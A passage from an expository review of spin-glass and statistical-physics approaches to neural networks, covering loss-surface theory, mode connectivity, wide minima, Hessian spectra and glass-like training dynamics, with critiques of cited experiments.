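The reported probability assumes that the head was chosen in advance, but it was chosen as the best of 144. The fit explains 47.8 per cent of the variance, which for 20 prompts corresponds to a probability of about 0.0007. A Bonferroni correction multiplies this by the number of heads and gives 0.1, so the result fails the usual 5 per cent threshold. Passing would require a correlation of about 0.72 in either direction. Bonferroni is somewhat too strict if the heads' predictions resemble one another. A better test would shuffle the model's preferences among the prompts many times, search all 144 heads each time, and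 count how often the best correlation reaches 0.70. Testing the chosen head on new prompts would be better still.

The intervention results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that they confirm a causal link. For the prompt "Lions are carnivores. Cows are", the model wrongly prefers "omnivores" to "herbivores" by a score difference of 0.85. Removing an antagonistic head should have reduced this difference, but increased it slightly, to 0.88. Removing a first-layer control head that had shown little correlation increased it to 1.72.

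The calculation also has two weaknesses that using more prompts would not fix. It feeds the original token vectors into every head, although a head in the fourth layer receives vectors already changed by three earlier layers. It also derives the predicted preference from the ordinary formula for a head's output, so even a strong correlation would not be evidence for the magnetic description over the usual one.

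### A different object built from the same weights

The main objection to these constructions is that a feedforward network runs in one direction and has no temperature or equilibrium. In the magnet, later layers also act on earlier ones. A network with two hidden units shows the difference. Each unit outputs the sign of its summed input. An input of +1 reaches the hidden units through weights of 2 and 1, and their outputs reach the output unit through weights of 3 and −2. The network sets both hidden units to +1 and the output to $\operatorname{sign}(3-2)=+1$.

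With the input spin held at +1, this configuration has an energy of −4 in the magnet. Flipping the second hidden spin lowers the energy to −6, because the spin then satisfies its strong coupling to the output, though it no longer satisfies its weaker coupling to the input. The state that the network computes is therefore not the magnet's lowest-energy state.

Networks that make identical predictions can correspond to different magnets. The rescaling of ReLU networks that Mason-Williams and colleagues used changes the magnet without changing any prediction. For example, in a chain of three units with two weights of 1, multiplying one weight by 10 and dividing the other by 10 lowers the minimum energy from −2 to −10.1. The magnets' melting temperatures and overlap curves can therefore differ too.

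Barney and colleagues trained a network whose units take only two values, and the corresponding magnet evolved much like that of the ReLU network. This addresses the part of the objection about the difference between spins and continuous units, but not the part about the direction of the connections. Li calls copying the weights into couplings "naïve" and leaves open how faithfully spins can represent continuous units.

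Honkoop discusses the direction of the connections in transformers, where one token can attend strongly to another without receiving attention in return. In an energy made of pairwise terms, only the average of $J_{ij}$ and $J_{ji}$ counts, so a coupling of +1 one way and −1 the other disappears entirely. A possible remedy is the kinetic Ising model, in which the spins at one time step respond to those at the previous step:

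$$P\big(s_{i,t}=+1\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2h_{i,t}/T}},\qquad h_{i,t}=\sum_jJ_{ij}\,s_{j,t-1}.$$

Honkoop tried to include this in simulations of a transformer-like magnet, but the sampling method assumed equilibrium and worked worse with it. The final simulations used symmetric interactions and random couplings instead of trained ones. They showed replica symmetry breaking at low temperature and weak field, but Honkoop cautions that results for such equilibrium models may not apply to practical transformers.

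The kinetic model would fit a feedforward network naturally if each layer counted as one time step. At zero temperature it reproduces a network of two-valued units exactly, including the example with two hidden units. At higher temperatures, $T$ represents noise in the units. In the example, the second hidden unit takes its correct value 88 per cent of the time at $T=1$. Researchers could measure the temperature at which a trained network stops recognising digits and check whether that temperature rises with training as $T_c$ does.

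The objection does not apply to restricted Boltzmann machines, which are spin systems by design. In the teacher-student theory that Thériault describes, the student's weights also act as spins, and their magnetic phase directly shows what the student has learned. The student has learned nothing about the teacher's patterns in the paramagnetic phase, has recovered them at least partly in the ferromagnetic phase, and has frozen into patterns unrelated to them in the spin-glass phase.

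For a feedforward network, only experiments can establish a link of this kind between phase and performance. The hidden order found by Barney and colleagues offers a direct way to test for one, since their equations give a preferred sign for every unit. If this pattern of signs encodes the task, it should resemble the activity that real images produce in the network, and removing it from the weights should harm recognition more than removing a random pattern of the same strength.

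## The loss surface as a spin-glass energy landscape

When the weights vary instead of the spins, as in Gardner's approach, the training loss serves as the energy. Training then descends a landscape with one dimension per weight and stops where the gradient is zero. If the landscape is rugged, training should get stuck in poor local minima. Small networks had a reputation for this around 1990, yet large networks trained from different random starts usually perform about equally well. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) proposed an explanation based on a known property of spin glasses.

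### The spherical p-spin model

The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model couples spins in pairs. The $p$-spin model couples them in groups of $p$, and in its spherical version the spins are continuous numbers $w_i$ with a fixed mean square:

$$E(w)=\frac{1}{\Lambda^{(p-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_p=1}^{\Lambda}X_{i_1\dots i_p}\,w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_p},\qquad \frac1\Lambda\sum_{i=1}^{\Lambda}w_i^2=1 .$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the number of spins, and the couplings $X$ are independent normal random variables with variance 1. A critical point is a configuration where the energy has no slope along the sphere. Its index is the number of independent directions in which the energy curves downwards. A minimum has index 0, while at a saddle point the energy curves down in at least one direction and up in at least one other. The curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

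In this model the energy of a critical point almost determines its index. At energy $\Lambda u$, the Hessian is a random symmetric matrix plus the same constant, $-pu$, in every direction. By the semicircle law, which Bonnaire, Ghio and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics*, derive, the eigenvalues of such a random matrix fill an interval around zero. Its half-width here is $2\sqrt{p(p-1)}$. All the curvatures are therefore positive once $u$ falls below $-E_\infty$, where

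$$E_\infty=2\sqrt{\frac{p-1}{p}} .$$

For $p=3$ this threshold is $u=-1.633$. At critical points with $u=0$, half of all directions lead downhill. The share falls to 20 per cent halfway to the threshold and to 2 per cent nine tenths of the way there. The lowest energy is $u=-1.657$, so practically every minimum lies in a band that covers the bottom 1.5 per cent of the landscape's depth. The lowest layer of this band contains only minima, the next adds saddle points with one downhill direction, and so on. With 1,000 spins, the leading-order formulas give about half a million minima among roughly $10^{150}$ critical points. Antonio Auffinger, Gérard Ben Arous and Jiří Černý proved these results in 2010.

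### From a network to a spin glass

Choromanska and colleagues start from an exact identity. In a ReLU network with one output and $H$ layers of weights, a path runs from one input through one unit per hidden layer to the output. The output is a sum over all paths,

$$Y=q\sum_{\text{paths}}X_{\text{path}}\,A_{\text{path}}\,w^{(1)}w^{(2)}\cdots w^{(H)} ,$$

where $X$ is the input at the start of the path, $A$ is 1 if every unit on the path is active and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is a scale factor. A network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units has a million paths but only 20,100 weights. Five premises turn this sum into the energy of a spin glass:

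1. Each path has its own normally distributed input, independent of all the others.
2. Each path is active with the same probability, whatever the input.
3. Most weights are redundant, so a small set of distinct values can replace them.
4. Every product of $H$ distinct values occurs about equally often among the paths.
5. The sum of the squared weights is fixed.

The number of distinct values, $\Lambda$, is the $H$-th root of the number of paths. Averaging over the active paths then gives the $p$-spin energy with $p=H$. Two common losses, the absolute error and the hinge loss, equal this energy apart from constants. To get this result for the hinge loss, which is zero for examples that the network classifies with enough margin, Choromanska and colleagues also assume that whether an example has zero loss is random and independent of the network's output.

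If the premises hold, the minima of a large network have losses in a narrow band above the lowest loss. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent gets past the saddle points at higher loss and stops in this band, where any minimum is nearly as good as the best. Finding the lowest minimum would take exponentially long and would often lead to overfitting.

### Experiments with 1,000 networks of each size

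To test the idea, they trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, 1,000 networks for each of five sizes. They also ran gradient descent from 1,000 starting points on spin glasses with 25 to 500 spins. Small systems of both kinds often ended at poor minima. As the size increased, the final losses moved closer together, and the spin-glass losses gathered near the threshold $-E_\infty$. The network losses still moved closer together after the researchers rescaled them with a fitted curve to make the sizes comparable.

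| Hidden units | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between training loss and test loss | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The correlation between training and test loss falls as networks grow, so a slightly lower training loss is a weaker sign of a lower test loss in a large network than in a small one. This supports the view that searching for the global minimum is not worthwhile. Choromanska and colleagues also computed Hessians for networks with up to 100 hidden units and found that only about 1 per cent of the curvatures were negative, so the networks had not stopped at high saddle points.

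The experiments support the observation better than they support the theory. The networks in the experiment have one hidden layer, so $H=2$ and the corresponding energy is a quadratic function on a sphere. Such a function has only two minima, which are mirror images of each other, and its band has no width because both ends lie at $-\sqrt2$. The theory therefore gives no band of different minima for these networks. The narrowing is also weak evidence for a spin glass, since fluctuations shrink with size in many systems that average over many parts.

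### The premises compared with real networks

Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, called the assumptions "possibly unrealistic" and asked other researchers whether some of them could go.

The assumption about inputs is the least realistic. In the example with a million paths, it requires a million independent numbers, but an image provides only 100, each shared by 10,000 paths. Paths also share weights.

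The premise about activations removes the network's nonlinearity, because the input normally determines which units are active. For example, a single ReLU unit with input 1 and desired output 1 has the loss $\frac12(1-\max(0,w))^2$. For every negative $w$ the unit is off, the loss is 1/2 and the slope is zero, so gradient descent starting there never reaches the solution at $w=1$. If the unit were active at random, regardless of its weight, the average output would have no such flat region.

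As evidence of redundancy, Choromanska and colleagues cite a finding that up to 95 per cent of a network's weights can be predicted from the rest. They also trained a network whose weights could take only three values and lost less than 2.5 per cent in accuracy. But the example network has only 100 distinct values for 20,100 weights, so 99.5 per cent would have to be redundant. A network limited to three values can still learn by changing which connection has which value, but the premise that all products occur equally often rules this out.

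The fixed sum of squares also matters because, without it, minima need not be separate points. For example, a linear network with two weights in series and a target of 1 has zero loss wherever $w_1w_2=1$, which is a pair of curves.

Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, points out that the premises together also remove the desired outputs from the final formula, so the loss is the same whatever the labels are. The formula describes the loss on a single example, whereas training minimises the average over many.

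Kawaguchi then proved a stronger result with fewer assumptions. In a linear network, which has several layers but no activation function, every local minimum of the squared loss is a global minimum, under mild conditions on the data. All other critical points are saddle points. With two or more hidden layers, some saddle points have no direction of negative curvature. For the loss $\frac12(1-w_1w_2)^2$, the curvature at $w_1=w_2=0$ is −1 along the diagonal, so a small disturbance is enough to start the descent. For $\frac12(1-w_1w_2w_3)^2$, every second derivative at zero vanishes, so training that starts nearby leaves slowly. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) shows that every local minimum is also global for any convex differentiable loss if the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input layer or the output layer.

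Kawaguchi also applied the result to ReLU networks, dropping five of Choromanska and colleagues' seven assumptions and weakening the other two, which concern the activations. Averaging over random activations makes the ReLU network linear again, so the proof does not cover the trap in the one-unit example. It still shows that a landscape can lack poor minima without any random couplings.

Other papers derived spin-glass models differently. In *On the Energy Landscape of Deep Networks*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2015) derived a spherical spin glass as an approximation for networks with sparse random weights, although weights do not stay random during training. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) extends the original argument to networks whose connections skip layers. These networks correspond to a spin glass with a mixture of group sizes $p$.

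### Low-loss paths between separately trained networks

The spin-glass model also predicts that the energy barriers between minima grow at least in proportion to the number of spins, so they do not shrink relative to the landscape's depth in larger systems. Test errors along straight lines between trained networks seem to fit this prediction. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and averaged their weights. Halfway between two VGG-16 networks, the test error reached 90 per cent, which is chance level. For two kinds of residual network, the worst errors along the line were 80 and 66 per cent.

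Curved routes gave the opposite result. Garipov and colleagues joined the endpoints $\hat w_1$ and $\hat w_2$ with two straight segments that meet at a trainable point $\theta$. At each step they picked a random position on the route, measured the loss there and moved $\theta$ to reduce it. A single bend was enough to keep the loss and test error nearly constant along the whole route, a property researchers call mode connectivity.

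Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, independently found such paths with a method chemists use for molecules. The method places a chain of intermediate networks between two minima, moves each one downhill at right angles to the chain, and adds more where the loss is still high. They connected ten minima for each design. The table gives some of their results, with the barrier as a share of an untrained network's loss.

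| Network and images | Training loss at minima | Highest loss on path | Barrier as share of untrained loss | Test error at minima | Highest test error on path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, 12 filters, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 4.1% | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| One convolutional layer, 96 filters, CIFAR-10 | 0.332 | 0.390 | 2.5% | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.7% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
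| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 0.2% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 5.5% | 30.3% | 32.4% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.4% | 23.7% | 24.6% |

On CIFAR-10 the barriers almost vanish in deep networks. The trend is less regular on CIFAR-100, where ResNet-56 has a higher barrier than ResNet-20. All these figures are upper bounds, because a better search might find a lower path.

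The networks along a path differ in their predictions as well as their weights. In Draxler and colleagues' experiments, any two deep minima shared at most 70 per cent of their misclassified images. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of the network at one end of a path and the network 40 per cent of the way along it, and the pair did as well as two independently trained networks.

Extra units can make such paths possible. Take a linear network with one hidden unit, incoming weight $w$, outgoing weight $v$ and a target of $wv=1$. The solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on separate curves, and any route between them crosses $wv=0$, where the loss is 1/2. With a second hidden unit the condition becomes $w_1v_1+w_2v_2=1$. Setting $w_1=v_1=\cos\varphi$ and $w_2=v_2=\sin\varphi$ satisfies it for every angle, so turning $\varphi$ from 0 to 180 degrees takes the first unit from (1, 1) to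 (−1, −1) at zero loss. At 90 degrees the first unit contributes nothing and the second produces the whole output. Draxler and colleagues describe a similar exchange, in which a helper unit lets two others swap roles. They also cite an earlier study that found high barriers in a network with three hidden units and none after adding more.

Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) later strengthened this picture in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, where they found volumes of low loss that connect many trained networks at once. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports Quynh Nguyen's proof that, in sufficiently overparameterised networks with piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU, the weights whose loss lies below any chosen level form one connected region.

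These findings support Choromanska and colleagues' observation that large networks seldom get stuck at a poor minimum, but contradict their explanation for it. The small barriers confirm that separately trained networks reach similar losses. In the spin glass, this happens because many isolated valleys have nearly the same depth, whereas in deep networks the solutions that training finds belong to a connected region of low loss. Poor minima may still exist in places where training rarely ends.

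Connected does not mean freely explored. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, measured the Hessian along such paths for residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. The loss stayed nearly flat, but the curvature rose steeply away from the endpoints. Random batches make training noisy, roughly like a temperature $T$, and a noisy system spends less time where the valley is narrow. If the curvature across the path is $g(y)$ at position $y$, the noise acts like an extra energy

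$$V_{\text{eff}}(y)=\frac T2\log g(y)$$

for each steep direction. (The paper's formula omits the factor 1/2.) A 10 per cent rise in curvature lowers the probability of a position by only 5 per cent if it affects one direction, but by a factor of about $10^{20}$ if it affects 1,000. When Di Carlo and colleagues started networks partway along a path and confined them to it, training pushed them back towards an endpoint, even where the loss rose slightly on the way. The push was stronger with smaller batches and higher learning rates. Without the constraint, the networks left the path in other directions, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would return them to the same minimum.

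### Rare but accessible solutions

The spin-glass argument counts minima to find the most common kind, but training may end at a different kind. The clearest example is the perceptron with weights of +1 or −1. Its typical solutions are isolated, so the landscape resembles flat ground with a few tiny holes. Search methods that sample configurations at equilibrium get stuck, yet simple learning rules find solutions quickly.

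*Clustering of solutions in the symmetric binary perceptron* (2019) attributes this to rare dense regions of solutions. The usual calculation misses them because it weights all solutions equally, and most solutions are isolated. Physicists detect the dense regions with the local entropy, the logarithm of the number of solutions within a given distance of a configuration. At the core of such a region, nearly every configuration is a solution. According to *Unveiling the structure of wide flat minima in neural networks* (2021), these regions lie where large-margin solutions crowd together, and such solutions remain solutions when their weights change slightly.

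Recent results connect this geometry to what algorithms can achieve. The main result of *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) is its title, where "stable" means that an algorithm's output changes little when the data change slightly. Above a critical number of examples, even the dense regions become inaccessible. In *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026) found that accepting some training errors in this regime let their algorithm find weights that generalise, although it could not find a perfect fit.

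Continuous weights allow a direct comparison with mode connectivity. In *The star-shaped space of solutions of the spherical negative perceptron*, Annesi, Lauditi and colleagues (2023) gave Gardner's perceptron a negative required margin, so that each example rules out only a cap of the sphere and the remaining solution space is not convex. With a required margin of −0.5 and as many examples as weights, the shortest route between two typical solutions crosses a barrier. But a solution with a margin above −0.17 has a barrier-free shortest route to almost every other solution. Two typical solutions can therefore be connected through such a solution by a route with one bend, like the routes in Garipov and colleagues' experiments.

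Annesi and colleagues call this region star-shaped. For typical solutions, it breaks up close to the number of examples at which replica symmetry breaks. The solutions that gradient descent finds with a standard classification loss have larger margins and stay connected up to a somewhat larger number of examples. Spin-glass theory describes both the connected and disconnected regimes, and the ratio of examples to weights determines which one applies. The calculation uses the replica method and random data, so it supports the same picture for deep networks only by analogy.

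*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reports that networks with one or two layers of continuous weights also have rare wide minima alongside far more numerous narrow ones. It also reports that wide minima generalise better in experiments with deeper networks. Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, therefore link learning to these rare regions rather than to typical states. But width alone is an unreliable measure of generalisation, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes the curvature without changing the network's predictions.

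### Curvature from symmetry

The spin-glass model also predicts the distribution of curvatures at a minimum. For $p=3$ at the threshold energy, this distribution is a semicircle from 0 to 9.8, with only 2 per cent of the curvatures below a twentieth of the largest. In trained networks, by contrast, most curvatures are close to zero and a few outliers are much larger. In classifiers, the number of outliers roughly matches the number of classes. Choromanska and colleagues themselves noted the many near-zero curvatures.

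Later random-matrix models reproduce a bulk with outliers by adding a few strong directions to the noise, as in the theory of weight matrices. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) objects that these models assume a random matrix instead of deriving the pattern from the learning problem. The models also apply to very large matrices, whereas the same pattern appears in tiny networks. A shortage of training examples does not explain the near-zero curvatures either, because they persist when the examples far outnumber the weights.

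Arjevani derives the pattern from exact symmetry and its breaking. For example, a 3 × 3 matrix with 1 in each diagonal entry and 0.2 everywhere else is unchanged when any two coordinates are exchanged. Its eigenvalues are 1.4, 0.8 and 0.8, and the symmetry forces the last two to be equal. Raising one diagonal entry to 1.1 breaks the symmetry and splits the equal pair into a close cluster, 0.86 and 0.80, while the largest eigenvalue becomes 1.44.

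Arjevani compares a network with a nearby reference case that has more symmetry, such as one with some biases removed or the data rearranged. Symmetry forces many curvatures in the reference case to be exactly zero and others to be equal. In the original network, these equal curvatures differ slightly. With $k$ classes of normally distributed inputs, one curvature that occurs $k-1$ times in the reference case becomes $k-1$ separate outliers, which explains why the number of outliers follows the number of classes. The relevant symmetries combine those of the data with those of the network's response to small weight changes. The permutation symmetry of the units is not enough, because exchanging units usually changes the weights of a trained network.

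Explanations that tie the outliers to the number of outputs allow very few of them in a regression task with a single output. Arjevani studied such a task and found that the number of outliers grows in proportion to the number of inputs, as this account predicts from symmetry. The detailed derivations cover three-layer ReLU networks on artificial data, while the applications to convolutional networks and transformers are still sketches. Photographs have no exact symmetry between classes, so applying the theory to them depends on finding a reference case close enough for the splitting to remain small.

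## Whether training slows down like a glass

If a network's loss surface resembles the energy landscape of a glass, training should slow down as a glass does after sudden cooling (a quench). The two processes start alike, since random initial weights correspond to the disordered state at high temperature and gradient descent then lowers the loss quickly. Researchers have compared the later motion of the weights with the dynamics of spin glasses and of structural glasses, such as window glass, whose particles are arranged irregularly.

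### Four signatures of glassy dynamics

Slow relaxation means that a system's energy approaches its final value slowly. At high temperature, the approach is usually exponential, but Qu, Pan and Jin (2026) note in *Relaxation of quenched structural glasses* that it follows a power law in many glassy systems. With an exponent of 0.5, getting ten times closer to the final energy takes 100 times as long.

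Ageing means that the speed of change depends on how long the system has already been evolving. To measure it in a network with $M$ weights, researchers save the weights after a waiting time $t_w$, continue training for a time $t$, and calculate the mean square displacement

$$\Delta(t_w,t_w+t)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(w_i(t_w+t)-w_i(t_w)\big)^2 .$$

At equilibrium, $\Delta$ depends only on $t$. In an ageing system it also depends on $t_w$, and in the simplest solvable glass models its long-time part depends only on the ratio $t/t_w$. At an age of 1,000 steps, such a system takes 1,000 steps to move as far as it moved in 100 steps at an age of 100.

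Ageing can also occur on a smooth landscape with nothing random in it. Take a single weight with the loss $e^{-w}$, which is roughly the cross-entropy loss (the standard loss for classifiers) on an example the network already classifies correctly. Gradient descent gives $w=\log t$ at long times, so the squared displacement is $[\log(1+t/t_w)]^2$, which depends only on $t/t_w$, and the loss falls as the power law $1/t$.

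In a structural glass, neighbouring particles cage each particle, trapping it in a small space for a long time before it escapes. Its mean squared displacement rises, stays on a plateau and then rises again. Spin glasses show the same plateau, although spins do not physically block one another. For continuous spins with a mean square of 1, the plateau lies at $2(1-q)$, where $q$ is the Edwards-Anderson order parameter.

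The most demanding signature of a glass is a relaxation time that grows without limit as the temperature approaches a critical value above zero. The relaxation time is how long the system takes to lose a set share of its resemblance to an earlier configuration.

### Jamming and the overparameterisation transition

A network that is too small to fit its training data is underparameterised. The change to an overparameterised network resembles jamming, the point at which packed particles can no longer avoid pressing on one another. Suppose particles repel only when they overlap, and each overlap adds energy equal to half the square of its depth. Ten rods of length 1 fit around a ring of circumference 10 without overlapping, so the energy is zero. With eleven rods, the lowest-energy arrangement spreads the overlap evenly, 1/11 at each contact, and the total energy is 1/22.

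The quadratic hinge loss has the same form. For an example with label $y=\pm1$ and network output $f$, it is

$$\ell=\tfrac12\max(0,\,1-yf)^2 .$$

The weights correspond to the positions of particles, and each training example imposes a constraint, like the requirement that two particles must not overlap. The loss on an example is zero when the network classifies it with enough margin, just as two separated particles have no interaction energy. More examples per weight correspond to a denser packing.

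In *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025) located this transition for networks with six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights. The networks had to classify MNIST digits as even or odd from ten numbers per image. Their final loss fell from about $10^{-2}$ to about $10^{-10}$ near 0.18 weights per example, or about 10,800 weights for the 60,000 images. Gardner's perceptron needs 0.5 weights per example, but its labels are random, whereas a digit's shape determines whether it is even or odd. Some networks above the transition still failed to reach zero loss, depending on their initial weights, so the threshold depends on the training method as well as on whether solutions exist.

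The same study found a second transition with a penalty $\frac\lambda2\lVert W\rVert^2$ on large weights. Every network ended with all its weights at zero when $\lambda$ was above about 0.03, but networks from different random starts ended in different minima when it was lower. The same effect appears with only two weights. The loss $\frac12(1-w_1w_2)^2+\frac\lambda2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ has a single minimum at zero if $\lambda\ge1$ and two minima, at $w_1=w_2=\pm\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, if $0<\lambda<1$. Any positive penalty also removes the first transition, because it tilts the flat regions of zero loss.

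### Trained networks and the 3-spin glass

In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) compared the training of four networks with the spherical $p$-spin model for $p=3$, the kind of spin glass behind Choromanska and colleagues' argument about minima. The networks were a network with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units, one with three fully connected layers, a small convolutional network and ResNet-18. They trained them on standard image datasets by stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate, in most cases continuing long after the networks reached perfect training accuracy.

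Training went through three stages.

| Stage | Training loss | Displacement of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Nearly constant | Independent of age |
| Middle | Falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time | Ageing |
| Late | Close to zero | Diffusion, with no further ageing |

The last entry must be corrected for the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples and changes in strength during training. Baity-Jesi and colleagues divided each displacement by the noise strength at the waiting time, which brought the late curves together. The ResNet-18 runs were too short to show this stage fully, and the curves for deeper residual networks coincided less well.

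The 3-spin glass also ages after a quench, but a large system does not stop ageing on any time scale it can reach. Its energy stays near that of the highest and widest minima, and reaching lower energies would take a time exponential in the number of spins. Its displacement also has a plateau, unlike that of the networks.

Both systems slow down without crossing barriers. In the glass, fewer and fewer directions lead downhill, and the remaining ones are almost flat. Baity-Jesi and colleagues infer something similar for the networks, partly because the network with 10,000 hidden units also aged, and they had modelled it on a type of network that provably has no barriers if it is wide enough.

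When Baity-Jesi and colleagues reduced that network from 10,000 hidden units to 10, its loss levelled off above zero. The displacement curves now coincided at short times and separated by age at longer times, as in the glass. They conjectured a phase transition between an easy overparameterised regime and a glassy underparameterised one. The two sizes are too far apart to show where the transition would lie or how sharp it would be.

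### Ten thousand small networks at a controlled temperature

Kerr Winter and Janssen looked for the signatures on both sides of the transition, using about ten thousand networks in total. They first trained each network by stochastic gradient descent, then switched to Langevin dynamics, which adds artificial thermal noise to gradient descent:

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=-\mu\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}+\xi_i .$$

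Here $\mu$ is the learning rate, and the random force $\xi_i$ has a variance proportional to the temperature $T$. They measured $Q(t)$, the fraction of weights that lie within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of their values at the waiting time. They defined the relaxation time as the time at which $Q$ fell to 0.9.

| Network | Relaxation time as the temperature falls | Caging | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
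| Regularised ($\lambda=0.01$) | Grows as $1/T$, then stays constant | None | At low temperature |
| Underparameterised | Grows as $1/T$, then stays constant | None | At low temperature, but weaker |
| Overparameterised | Grows as $1/T$ throughout | None | None |

The $1/T$ growth in relaxation time is expected if the weights diffuse freely. In the first two kinds of network, the slopes of the landscape move the weights more than noise does at low temperature, so the relaxation time stops growing. In overparameterised networks, the relaxation time grows without limit only as $T$ approaches zero, where neither noise nor slope moves the weights. A glass would freeze at a temperature above zero. Kerr Winter and Janssen conclude that the networks do not have an unambiguous glass phase.

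They suggest that the networks show no caging because the basins of the loss surface have no typical size. A particle's cage is roughly as wide as the particle, but a basin in weight space can be narrow in some directions and extremely long in others. The low-loss paths that Draxler and colleagues found between separately trained networks are consistent with this explanation.

The study also reports a quantitative match with glass theory. After rescaling time, the curves for different temperatures followed $Q\propto t^{-0.48}$, close to the exponent of −0.5 in a simplified version of mode-coupling theory, a theory of how liquids become glasses. But free diffusion predicts the same exponent. For a weight that diffuses with constant $D$,

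$$Q(t)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{4Dt}}\right)\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\pi Dt}}\quad\text{at long times.}$$

(The paper's formula has an extra factor of $2/\sqrt\pi$, which would make $Q$ start above 1.) The same power law appeared in the overparameterised networks, which show simple diffusion at every temperature, so the exponent is poor evidence for glassiness. Kerr Winter and Janssen reject another apparent match, in how the final value of $Q$ depends on temperature, because the penalty on large weights explains it.

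The ageing at low temperature is better supported, although the waiting times covered less than a factor of ten, too narrow a range to determine how the ageing depends on waiting time. At low temperatures the weights also separated into a mobile and a nearly immobile group, as particles do in a glass. In the CIFAR-10 networks, this happened only in the regularised and underparameterised cases. Units whose ReLU output is zero for every input could produce such a split, because the gradient of the loss with respect to their weights is zero. Checking which units the immobile weights belong to would test this.

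Averages over a whole network can also hide differences between its layers. In the simulated network of *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025), the central layers reached equilibrium after about 10,000 units of time, while layers near the input and output were still out of equilibrium.

### Bach chorales and critical slowing down

Hertz and Tyrcha (2025), in *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, studied the region around the transition more closely. They trained recurrent networks, in which units also receive their own layer's outputs from the previous time step, to predict the next chord in 80 Bach chorales containing 4,597 chord changes.

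For a given target loss, the training time grew approximately as

$$\tau\propto\frac{1}{w-w_c},$$

where $w$ is the number of units per layer and $w_c$ a critical width. With two layers and a target of 0.01 bits per output, $w_c$ was about 64, so by this formula a network with 74 units per layer takes twice as long as one with 84. Deeper networks needed fewer weights to reach the same target: about 20,900 with one layer, 18,100 with two and 15,000 with five. The slowdown also appeared with a different set of chorales, and with the quadratic hinge loss and no batch noise.

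Physicists call such a divergence critical slowing down, and spin glasses show it at the edge of their glass phase. In the chorale experiment, some divergence is built into the definition of $w_c$, because a network whose loss levels off exactly at the target needs infinitely long to reach it. If the loss approaches its final value as $t^{-a}$ and that final value changes linearly with the width, the training time grows as $(w-w_c)^{-1/a}$. Hertz and Tyrcha measured $a$ as 0.83 close to the transition and 1.16 for a somewhat wider network, which gives roughly the observed law. The critical slowing down is therefore mostly a consequence of the slow decay of the loss, not a separate sign of a glass.

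Their ageing experiment used two-layer networks with 30, 68 and 90 units per layer, which are underparameterised, nearly critical and overparameterised respectively. They corrected the displacement for the changing noise throughout each run. In the smallest network, the curves for all waiting times $t_w$ depended only on $t/t_w$ at long times, as in several spin-glass models.

The widest network aged at shorter waiting times and stopped only when the loss was close to its lower limit. If the overparameterised side corresponds to the normal phase of a spin glass, this network should not have aged at all. Hertz and Tyrcha explain that the theory applies only to waiting times much longer than any relaxation time in the system. A network meets this condition only when it has finished learning, so its earlier ageing does not contradict the theory.

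This removes the contradiction but does not explain the ageing, and Hertz and Tyrcha say that the reason for the long, power-law approach lies outside the analogy. Part of the reason may be their cross-entropy loss, which can produce both ageing and a power law even in a model with a single weight. The overparameterised networks that did not age had a hinge loss, whose slope is exactly zero once every example has enough margin. Those networks had also mostly finished learning before the measurement began, which could also explain why they did not age. Repeating the chorale ageing experiment with the hinge loss would separate these two explanations.

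The results on ageing come from single runs. Hertz and Tyrcha also write that Kerr Winter and Janssen observed something they called caging, but Kerr Winter and Janssen explicitly report finding none.

### Thermal noise and training noise

Langevin noise has the same strength for every weight and at every moment, which makes it possible to define a temperature. The noise in ordinary training differs between weights, changes over time and depends on the examples. With a hinge loss, this noise vanishes once the network fits every example, because all the gradients are then zero. The overparameterised networks in Kerr Winter and Janssen's experiment therefore diffused only because of the added Langevin noise, and would have stopped under ordinary training. Baity-Jesi and colleagues observed diffusion under ordinary training, but they used losses whose gradients never vanish entirely.

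Ordinary training also often lowers the learning rate on a schedule. This alone makes older networks move more slowly and can look like ageing. Hertz and Tyrcha reduce the problem by measuring time as the sum of the learning rates over all steps.

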